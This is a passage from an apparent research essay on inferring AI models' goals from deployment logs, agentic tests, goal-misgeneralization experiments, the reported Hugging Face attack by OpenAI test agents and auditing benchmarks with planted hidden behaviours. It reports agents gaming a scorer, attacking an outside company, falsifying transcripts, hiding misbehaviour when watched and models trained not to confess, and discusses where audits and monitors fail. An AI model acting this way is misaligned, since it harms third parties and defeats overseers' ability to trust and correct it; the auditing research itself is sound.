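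The correlation limits how much the two rankings can differ. If a single factor explains all of the agreement, and its correlations with the rankings are *a* and *b*, then *ab* = 0.973. Since neither can exceed 1, both must be at least 0.973. Other factors can then account for at most about 5% of the variation in either ranking (1 − 0.973²). Under either explanation, Petri's total score adds very little to ordinary chats for ranking these eleven models.

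Progress over time could also produce some of the agreement between the rankings. AEI's *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, an article from a US think tank, reports that misalignment scores on Petri fell substantially during 2025 at several developers, though not at xAI. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models tend to be better aligned on several measures. If newer models are better at everyday tasks and behave better in high-stakes tests, the rankings will agree even if the two improvements have separate causes. But by the calculation above, release date alone could explain the agreement only if it predicted both rankings almost perfectly, which is unlikely with models from several developers.

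The data also have some weaknesses. Some points in Leike's graph had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred the models from their release dates. They also worried that a judge from OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models. When they repeated the WildChat ranking with OpenAI's o3 as the judge, the order of the fifteen models barely changed, but that doesn't rule out a bias shared by both judges. A language model also scores Petri's conversations, so the results of both methods may reflect the same bias about how a good assistant sounds.

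Another complication is that developers train models to do better on such tests. AEI quotes Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, describing the auditor's score as a metric "to hill-climb on", meaning one to improve step by step. If this training had improved Anthropic's models only in Petri-like situations, they should have ranked lower on WildChat than on Petri. The two rankings agree closely, which is some evidence against that.

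### What would separate the two explanations

The cheapest test would be to split Petri's total into a score for high-stakes behaviour, such as deceiving overseers, and a score for ordinary failures. Researchers could then check whether the WildChat ranking still predicts high-stakes behaviour among models of similar general quality. Let W be the WildChat score, H the high-stakes score and Q a separate measure of general quality. The correlation between W and H that remains after allowing for Q is

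r(W, H | Q) = (r_WH − r_WQ × r_HQ) / √((1 − r_WQ²)(1 − r_HQ²))

Suppose W and Q correlate at 0.95, and H and Q at 0.88. If W and H correlate at 0.85, their correlation after controlling for Q is only 0.09, so general quality explains nearly all of the agreement. If W and H correlate at 0.93, the remaining correlation is 0.63, so ordinary chats contain information about high-stakes behaviour that general quality doesn't. But with eleven models, even 0.63 would be barely statistically significant, so the test needs many more models.

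Changing a model's training would give stronger evidence. Researchers could train a model to make fewer ordinary mistakes, using no examples about oversight or self-preservation, and see whether its high-stakes score on Petri also improves. They could also train a model to pursue a harmful aim while remaining accurate and polite in ordinary conversation. If that model did well on WildChat but badly on Petri's high-stakes score, a good record in ordinary chats would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden goals.

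Some evidence suggests that minor and serious failures can be connected. When Vaugrante and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers, it became more harmful in general. This makes it more plausible that a broad disposition underlies both kinds of failure, but it doesn't show that differences between released models have the same cause.

### What the records leave out

Developers can study only part of the real use of their models. OpenAI's sample came from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with files attached, business accounts, and use through the programming interface or the company's coding tool (except in the separate coding experiment). These exclusions could hide the behaviour an investigator is looking for. The model that promoted Bird Labs to business customers, for instance, behaved normally with users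 of the free service, so a sample like this one would not show the promotion.

Privacy measures also limit what researchers can learn from the conversations they study. In the Claude study, nobody at Anthropic read the conversations, and the system discarded labels that appeared in only one or a few of them. The researchers received totals for groups of conversations, so they could relate only two features at a time, such as the user's values and Claude's. To relate three, they had to analyse a second sample of 1.5 million conversations. A model that gave slanted advice only to certain users on certain topics could be hard to detect in such totals.

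The researchers still found some rare problems. Labels such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of which appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, led them to possible jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

Outside researchers can use WildChat instead, but it covers some kinds of behaviour much better than others. For each kind of misbehaviour, Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models by how often it occurred in WildChat and by how often it occurred in real use. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. For six kinds connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors in the rates predicted from WildChat were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

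Even large samples can miss very rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but it would happen about ten times a day on a service with a hundred million daily conversations.

### From a rate to a goal

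Even an accurate count of how often a model does something doesn't show what it is trying to achieve. The graders found that GPT-5.4 misrepresented its work as complete in about 259 of every 100,000 replies. Those replies may come from a goal of winning the user's approval, from training that rewarded answers that looked finished, or sometimes from mistakes about whether the work was done, and the total can include all three.

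An investigator can distinguish between these explanations by replaying a real conversation with one sentence changed. For example, the user might add that they would rather be told about a failure than have it hidden. A model whose goal is approval should then admit failure more often, while one that misjudged the task as complete should behave much as before. The added sentence could make the conversation look like a test, so the investigator can measure how often a separate copy of the model classifies the edited version as an evaluation.

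A low rate of misbehaviour is just as ambiguous, because it depends on how often a model has the opportunity. If a model has a real opportunity to prevent its replacement in one conversation in a million, and takes it every time, the rate in the logs is one in a million. To learn anything about a survival goal, investigators would need to count the opportunities as well as the attempts.

A model may also behave well because it expects someone to be watching. OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use the term "metagaming" for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, they report confirmed cases in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations. These rates are low, but they include only reasoning the model wrote down.

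A model in real use may still believe that someone is monitoring it, even though it is not being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that if a model behaves well because of this belief, the good behaviour may disappear when it thinks it is unobserved. They also warn that developers turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and then improve models against those tests, which could favour models that avoid detection. A falling rate of misbehaviour in the logs could therefore mean either that models are behaving better or that they are hiding misbehaviour better.

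Comparing conversations a model expects to be monitored with ones it expects to stay private could help tell these apart. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that a model might infer from a user's concerns about data retention that nobody is likely to log its actions. But developers are least likely to have records of the conversations in which users care most about privacy.

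## Behaviour in environments other than chat

Most conversations in deployment records end with a written reply, but when a model works with files, commands or a simulated world, researchers can also examine what it changed. These environments differ from questionnaires in four ways. Pursuing one outcome can use up steps that the model could have used for another. Researchers can check changes, such as a deleted file, without interpreting prose. The task takes many steps, so a tendency has many chances to appear. Finally, nobody asks the model to describe itself, so a learned self-description has less influence on the result.

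Few environments have all four features, and some that look agentic have none of them.

| Setting | Example | Cost of acting | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written dilemma that mentions tools | A model reads that it controls a company's email and writes what it would do | None | A written choice |
| Tool-using task described in text | The shutdown experiments with maths problems | Steps, or the chance to finish | Commands and results, often with written reasoning |
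| Game or simulated world | The maze with the useless key | Moves or points | Moves, positions and scores |
| Agent without language | A network that plays a video game from the screen | Moves or points | Moves, positions and scores |

A written dilemma is still a prompt-based test, even if it lists tools, because the model can only respond in writing. A language model may also receive a game as text, as GPT-OSS-20B did with its maze. Testing models outside chat doesn't remove evaluation awareness, since they easily recognise most agentic benchmarks as tests.

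A model can choose differently when its choice has consequences, even if only within a game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from direct questions, then used them to predict what the models would do in games. It compared predictions with choices only in the final round, where a player has no later moves to plan for, so poor planning can't explain a mismatch. The predictions were still wrong, most consistently about the model's own payoff.

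### Habits in everyday tasks

In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded how 18 models carried out 86 everyday tasks, three times each. The agents could search the web, run code and ask questions of a user played by GPT-5.6 Sol. An LLM grader labelled each run on 23 behavioural axes, such as whether the agent asked the user questions before its first answer, afterwards, both or never.

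Fourteen of the models also answered a multiple-choice question about their typical behaviour on each axis, ten times with the options shuffled. On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the axes, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, with answers that matched on 16 of the 23 axes, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, with 8.

Beating the 33.3% expected from random guessing is only weak evidence of self-knowledge. The models' profiles had an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical, so always naming the most common habit among AI agents would probably also have beaten 33.3%. The self-reports may therefore contain little knowledge of the particular model, which fits the earlier finding that self-descriptions are mostly generic. However, a model that splits almost evenly between two behaviours can name the wrong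 one and be only slightly inaccurate.

Erratic behaviour alone doesn't explain the mismatch. When Song and colleagues compared a model's profile from half of the tasks with profiles from the other half, the closest match was the same model 89.9% of the time. The habits also persisted through training. Gemma 4 12B's similarity to Claude Opus 5 was 0.604 before it was trained on Opus's runs, and 0.601 and 0.607 after training by two methods. Prompts changed some habits far more than others. An instruction to use many decorative symbols raised their heavy use from 3.2% to 96.5% of runs, but an instruction about handling missing information had no effect.

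AgentHabit still relies partly on the text channel, because one language model plays the user and another, Qwen3.8-27B, grades the record. The grader agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 83.5% of the labels they checked. A bias in the grader would matter most on axes that need judgment, such as whether the agent made its assumptions clear. A stable habit also isn't necessarily a goal. An agent that never asks questions may be trying to finish quickly, or it may never have learned to ask.

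### Preferences over who receives a donation

A preference between outcomes is closer to a goal. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to seven models' text-based choices between pairs of outcomes, and the rankings predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. This shows that the models chose consistently within one format, but not that a model would act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

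In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute had five unnamed frontier models choose between every pair of 72 potential donation recipients. They then tested whether the resulting rankings predicted the models' behaviour in tasks, without telling the models to act on their preferences.

| Test | Link with the model's preferences |
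|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to support | Strong in all five models (correlations of .94 to .98) |
| Refusing to give that advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five (.57 to .83) |
| Answering reading questions, with correct answers earning money for an entity | Better for preferred entities in two models (.55 and .64), worse in one, no clear link in two |
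| Agentic tasks with code and web tools, with success earning a donation | No significant effect in any model |

The correlations for advice are weaker evidence than they appear. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, so agreement between the answers is evidence of reliability more than validity. The researchers also told the models that they understood the decision was subjective, and acknowledge that this may have invited the models to use their own preferences.

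The effect on reading accuracy was real in two models but tiny. In the model with the stronger link, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The agentic experiment could not have detected an effect that small. For each model, it compared the five most and five least preferred entities on 53 general-assistant tasks and 16 cybersecurity tasks. Each entity had five runs per task, which gave each group 1,325 general-assistant runs and 400 cybersecurity runs. If half of the runs succeed and all are independent, the difference between groups has to reach roughly 4 percentage points on the general-assistant tasks and 7 on the cybersecurity tasks to be statistically significant.

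Slama and colleagues likewise advise caution about the null result. A different measure may also be more sensitive. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist in an agentic task depends on who will receive the donation. Persistence could vary even when the success rate doesn't, because an agent can give up early on tasks it would have failed anyway.

Even a precise null result would have more than one explanation. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may override the preferences, or that the preferences may be learned associations too weak to guide action. Their tasks also let a model act on a preference only by serving the user less well. A model could prefer that one charity get the money and still be unwilling to give its user worse help to achieve that.

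In the reading task, models sometimes said they refused because answering would be cheating, but the pattern of refusals suggested that the real cause was who would benefit. An investigator who relied on the stated reason would have missed this preference.

### An agent without language

An agent that neither reads nor writes should be much easier to understand if text were the main obstacle to identifying goals. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the left of each level, avoids obstacles and earns the game's only reward by collecting a coin at the far right.

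In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play CoinRun from screen images. The agent reliably reached the coin, and an observer would have said that it wanted the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

An agent whose goal is to reach the coin and one whose goal is to go right would take the same path on the training levels. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and watching a million such levels would not change the odds between the two goals.

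Moving the coin separates the two goals, but a success rate can still mislead. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the test, and the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, so the trained agent's success rate does not show that it was usually pursuing the coin. The small difference may come from the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive.

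Suppose an agent that seeks the coin would get it in 95% of levels, and an agent that simply goes right would get it by accident in 55%. If both goals are equally likely at first, one collected coin raises the probability that the agent seeks the coin to only 63%, while one missed coin lowers it to 10%. The most informative levels are therefore those in which the agent could easily have taken the coin but didn't.

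The agent might have learned to go right, or it might have been heading for the wall at the end of every level. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to distinguish the two, and these favoured going right. They also found that, in place of the intended goal, the part of the network that estimates future reward had learned to value a location, while the part that chooses moves had learned a direction. A probe of the first part could therefore indicate a different goal from the agent's behaviour, even if both measurements were accurate.

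Another of their games resembles the maze with the useless key. An agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. It can't have learned this habit from stories in which keys matter, so the ambiguity between wanting a thing and having learned that it is usually useful doesn't depend on language.

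Goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of the wrong goal, became much rarer when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. An investigator who knows how the training levels varied can therefore work out which goals the agent had no reason to distinguish, and design a test to distinguish them.

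### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The fullest attempt to infer their motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI.

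The investigators had over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts containing each agent's actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis and checked what they could themselves.

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol had examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives:

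| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail and note that the two motives were often hard to separate.

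The agents' circumstances are better evidence than the difference between 97 and 89. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had already found a way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would read their transcripts and reject those answers. Stolen solutions would have been of limited use to these agents, but information about the scorer might have helped them pass.

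Smith and colleagues describe this kind of inference, from beliefs and actions to desires. Records of the agents' actions show what they searched for, when they abandoned other work, and that over 90% of those already active on the message board joined in. The evidence for their belief about the scorer is what they wrote. Without that evidence, the same actions could easily look like a search for solutions, or like an interest in breaking into systems for its own sake.

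The evidence that agents wanted to help each other also combines actions with words. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts and whose results only others could use. Several of them believed their own tasks were already lost, so they may have sacrificed less than their actions suggest. One wrote "Our own utility maybe already near zero" before agreeing to end its run early. We can learn whether an agent believed this only from its reasoning. Another agent cancelled its experiment minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its own task too great.

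The agents may also have given some of the help because they treated assignments from each other as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases.

The written reasoning has an advantage over questionnaire answers because nobody had asked the agents to explain themselves. They also discussed cheating openly in it while expecting the scorer to read their transcripts, so they probably weren't writing it to deceive the scorer. But words such as "altruistic" and "collective" may come from familiar descriptions of cooperating machines. The refusals in Slama and colleagues' experiment also suggest that the reason a model writes down may not be what caused its behaviour.

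GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR used to read the transcripts, may also have introduced errors. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR found that, when reading a transcript, the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent in it. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR also couldn't rule out that the model was lying in its analysis. This uncertainty matters most for the finding that agents rarely reasoned about evading detection by humans, because a model sympathetic to the agents could produce that result by overlooking the evidence.

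### When agents falsify the record

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained results that agents had falsified. The known cases don't change the main conclusion. Even if seven of the 100 agents in the table had unreliable records, and all seven were among the 97 with an apparent interest in the scorer, that would leave 90 with such an interest. The known falsifications also involved small, obvious tests. But the search missed at least one case that the investigators knew about, and skilful falsification would be harder to find.

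Investigators normally trust a record of an agent's actions more than the agent's account of them. In this incident, the agents tampered with the record of their actions but made little effort to alter their reasoning. An investigator who discarded the reasoning would have been relying on the record they had tampered with.

Records outside the agents' control can help check the transcripts of what agents did. Hugging Face reported when it had cut off the agents' access, and its account matched the transcripts. The investigators also took a random sample of 100 messages and looked in the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. The results indicated that the transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant message activity. Such checks can confirm what agents did, but they are much less useful for explaining why.

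Falsifying a transcript makes sense only if someone is going to read it. This fits equally well with two motives: the agents were trying to satisfy the scorer, or they were trying to deceive OpenAI's staff. Choosing between these explanations again depends on the agents' written reasoning. In the cases METR saw, their reasoning about tampering always concerned the scorer and never people.

An experiment could test more directly whether the agents were trying to satisfy the scorer or hide from people. If researchers told some agents beforehand that the scorer would check only the answer, those trying to satisfy it should lose interest in the scorer and in altering their transcripts, but those hiding from people should not. METR could not run this experiment on the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated that model after the incident.

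## Tests on models with planted goals

METR could not check its account of the agents' motives against the truth. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a goal or hidden behaviour in a model through training, then asking investigators who haven't been told what it is to find it. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can measure how much each source of evidence adds to ordinary prompting.

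### The 2025 auditing game

The standard early example is the game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), in which human teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The objective was to exploit flaws in its reward model, the automated scorer that rates replies during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

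Four results are too few to show how much any one source of evidence contributed, and the same people can't repeat the audit once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the challenge to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent also uncovered the hidden goal. In one example, its interpretability tools suggested that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then went back to the model to check. Researchers can rerun an agent's audit as often as they like, but comparing tools fairly also requires many different target models.

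### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* provides 56 target models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Flattery appears in ordinary replies, but other behaviours appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

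Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Half of the targets learned from 3,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models confessed. In a post about the first release, Sheshadri and colleagues report confessions on about 9% of test prompts for demonstration-trained models and 51% for document-trained ones. They therefore used two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder method trained them on confessions that a language model had rewritten to remove the admission. The stronger method also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and reduced the rates to about 1% and 2% respectively.

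The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. In every setting it could chat with the target and set system prompts, and in most it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The team ran 16 audits for every target in every setting.

| Extra tool | Audits with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
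| Summaries of conversations produced by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Generated openings that the target's replies must continue | 51.6% |
| Generated contexts in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Generated passages of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools use another language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, its success rate was between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than with chat alone.

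White-box tools, which read or change a target's activations, were less useful. The study tested five, including sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and steering. After the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate on document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on demonstration-trained models the average stayed within a point of chat alone, at about 34%. After the stronger training, they did worse than chat alone by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on demonstration-trained ones.

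All the success rates above come from a corrected version of the benchmark. In the first version, a data error caused many of the models with the stronger training to write the user's next message as well as their own. The team retrained those models and repeated the audits.

### Evidence that the investigator fails to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They gave each tool's output to a language model that knew the planted behaviour and asked whether the output was strong evidence of that behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the investigator, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

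The investigator often didn't use the tool enough. In two thirds of the audits where text completion was available, the investigator never tried it. Other tools distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those audits it tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

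The investigator also had trouble turning a useful clue into the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the visible test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

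A tool's success rate depends on both the evidence in its output and the investigator using it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated demonstration-trained models, it gained nothing from white-box tools on average. A more capable investigator might do better with the same output, since recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than working out an unknown one.

### Hidden behaviour and speed of learning

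Another approach is to test how easily a model learns the suspected behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on a few hundred blatant examples of a behaviour, but allow only a small, random fraction *p* of the trainable weights to change. Their hypothesis is that a model that already shows the behaviour in some hidden context needs less training to show it everywhere. They measure this as

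R = behaviour score after training a fraction *p* of the weights / behaviour score after training all of them

An LLM grader supplies both scores from the model's replies to new prompts.

Kane and colleagues first tried this method on five small models that misbehaved only when the system prompt said that nobody would review their replies. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved controls, but training 5% of the weights distinguished all five. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search of prompts had failed to find in the model.

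Before using *AuditBench* models, Kane and colleagues checked whether the models showed their planted behaviours. To pass, a model had to meet two preregistered conditions on prompts meant to trigger the behaviour. It had to show the behaviour more than half of the time, and the 95% interval for the difference between its rate and the original model's had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Of the 13 models, 7 passed. Those that failed included the models planted with flattery, self-promotion and loyalty to Russia.

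A model could fail this check because the planting was weak, or because the original model already behaved much the same way, which seems possible for flattery. The check used versions built on Qwen3-14B, so it doesn't show that half of the Llama models behind the main *AuditBench* results are faulty. Sheshadri and colleagues had confirmed that every Llama target showed its planted behaviour more than the original model did, but this is a lower standard. If a target hardly ever shows that behaviour, a failed audit may be only weak evidence against the tool.

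Limited-parameter finetuning distinguished all seven remaining models from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the weights were trained. The training examples didn't have to match the planted behaviour exactly. For example, for the model that was sceptical of AI laws, the examples showed an assistant dismissing safety reviews and urging rapid deployment.

However, the original Qwen3-14B had none of the planted models' additional training, so some of the difference could come from that training rather than from the planted behaviour itself. *AuditBench* models with other planted behaviours would make better controls. An auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find the behaviour without a list of candidates.

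### Usefulness and independence

A tool's success rate shows how useful it is, but not whether its evidence is independent of other evidence. Suppose two tools each identify the planted behaviour in 28 of the 56 models, a success rate of 50%. If both succeed on the same 28, using the second adds nothing. If they succeed on different models, together they cover all 56. If their misses are independent, together they cover about 42.

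Measuring the overlap between two tools' misses requires each tool's success rate on each model. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that the two tools miss a given model's behaviour in separate audits. The chance that both miss it on a randomly chosen model is the average of *a* × *b* over all the models. If the misses are unrelated across models, this equals the average of *a* multiplied by the average of *b*. A higher figure means that the tools tend to fail on the same models.

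Sheshadri and colleagues give counts for two behaviours that illustrate the calculation. Each count covers 16 audits on each of four models.

| Investigator's tools | Agreeing with users who are wrong | Withholding help that could harm animals |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 17 of 64 found | 60 of 64 found |
| Chat and Petri's summaries | 41 of 64 found | 37 of 64 found |

If each behaviour is treated as one case, the two settings would both miss it 14.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% if their misses were unrelated. This result may not be typical, because Sheshadri and colleagues chose these behaviours to show that Petri can complement chat. But it does show that two prompt-based methods can miss quite different behaviours.

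Very different tools can also succeed on the same model. With chat alone, the investigator identified opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits of one document-trained model. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with either generated reply openings or generated passages of text. By contrast, no white-box tool helped to find favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, but having the target model write user messages revealed it in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

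*AuditBench* includes each tool's success rate on every target, so other researchers can do the calculation for all 56 models. The result would be informative but hard to interpret. Some of the overlap between tools would come from chat, which the investigator always had, or from the weaknesses of the language model that interpreted every tool's output. Differences in how strongly the targets show their behaviours would add to the overlap, because every tool is likely to miss a behaviour that hardly ever appears. Researchers could reduce these problems by scoring each tool's output without chat, using a different investigator for each tool, and comparing models with similarly strong behaviours.

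Conditional independence also depends on the errors methods make when the goal is absent. These success rates don't measure those errors, because every *AuditBench* target has a planted behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model, but two harmless models are too few to show whether different methods raise false alarms on the same models.

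*AuditBench* could supply many more controls, because a model with one planted behaviour usually lacks the other 13. For opposition to AI regulation, 52 of the 56 target models could serve as controls. Researchers could count how often each tool leads to a false guess of this behaviour and check whether two tools do so on the same models. They would need the ten guesses from every audit, which can't be recovered from the success rates. The models are public (the auditing-agents page on Hugging Face lists 154 models and 53 datasets), so others could repeat the audits and keep the guesses.

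The training against confession gives some indirect evidence of a shared error. The published averages imply that moving from the milder training to the stronger one lowered the success rate by about 10 points with white-box tools and about 3 points with chat alone. The training targeted only what the models said, so it should have had little effect on tools that measure something separate.

A commenter on the *AuditBench* forum post was surprised that training against prompting had made white-box tools so much less effective in the first version, and saw this as evidence against using interpretability for audits. Another replied that it was mainly evidence against current tools, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible.

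Both explanations attribute the tools' failure to what the training did to the hidden behaviour, but the training may instead have disturbed the activations in other ways. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied 19 models with planted habits and a tool that reads off which words an intermediate layer favours. The tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). This result can't settle the question for *AuditBench*, where three retrained models kept about 95% of the original model's ability to follow instructions.

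Kane and colleagues argue that combining limited-parameter finetuning with other methods allows greater confidence because it is "mechanistically different" from them. This is plausible, but the method still uses written examples and an LLM grader, and Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. Until someone compares its errors with those of other tools, we can only assume that it provides independent evidence.

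*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier game in which the UK AI Security Institute trained models to hide their abilities. Ten detection methods, including prompting, probes and further training, failed to identify these models reliably. Anyone who assumed the ten methods were independent would have been very confident that nothing was hidden.

### Goals that exist in writing

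Planting a goal through documents may make it unusually easy for text-based tools to find. The best tool in *AuditBench* has the target continue plain text, and half of the targets had learned their behaviour from 40,000 pieces of plain text about it. On these document-trained models, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. It succeeded in 58.0% of audits overall, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the other half, trained on demonstrations.

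The planted goal may be part of how the model describes itself in words, which is what text-based tools can access most easily. The instructions for writing the documents specified that PRISM-4 denies its behaviour, so the self-description could include both the secret and the denial. A goal that a model learned from rewards might have no written description, and text completion might then not reveal it.

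The tools found something that affects behaviour, since the models trained on documents acted on the content of those documents. But the training also made the models' self-descriptions match their behaviour. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, self-reports often failed to match behaviour that nobody had planted, so success on *AuditBench* may overstate how well text-based tools would work on ordinary models.

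Shenoy and colleagues planted known behaviours in hundreds of models, then trained a single add-on that made the models report those behaviours. With this add-on, the *AuditBench* investigator succeeded in 59% of audits, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison.

They also applied it to a replica of the model from the 2025 auditing game, which had 52 behaviours that served its hidden objective. The model admitted 16 of them, up from 2 without the add-on, but never admitted the objective itself, which was to maximise its reward model's score. An auditor could have collected all 16 accurate admissions without learning the goal behind them.

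Most of the behaviours in *AuditBench* are more like separate habits than goals. For example, one model invents citations about AI safety, and another gets more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Wanting users to become emotionally attached is more like a goal, but the investigator still only has to describe the behaviour, not show that it serves a lasting aim.

A planted goal can also be too narrow for an audit to trigger. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models that were secretly loyal to a particular party. Prompt-based audits failed to detect the loyalty when the auditor didn't know whom the models favoured, and did only modestly better when the auditor knew. Petri's conversations never activated the behaviour, so even a better reader could not have found the loyalty in its transcripts.

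Researchers would have to plant the same goal in several ways to show whether a tool detects the goal or a written description of it. They could train some models on documents about the goal, others on demonstrations, and others only with rewards for achieving it, then check that all of them pursue it equally strongly. A tool that succeeds only on the first group is probably detecting the description. An activation-based tool would add evidence that prompting doesn't provide if it succeeded equally well on all three groups and identified models that text-based tools missed.
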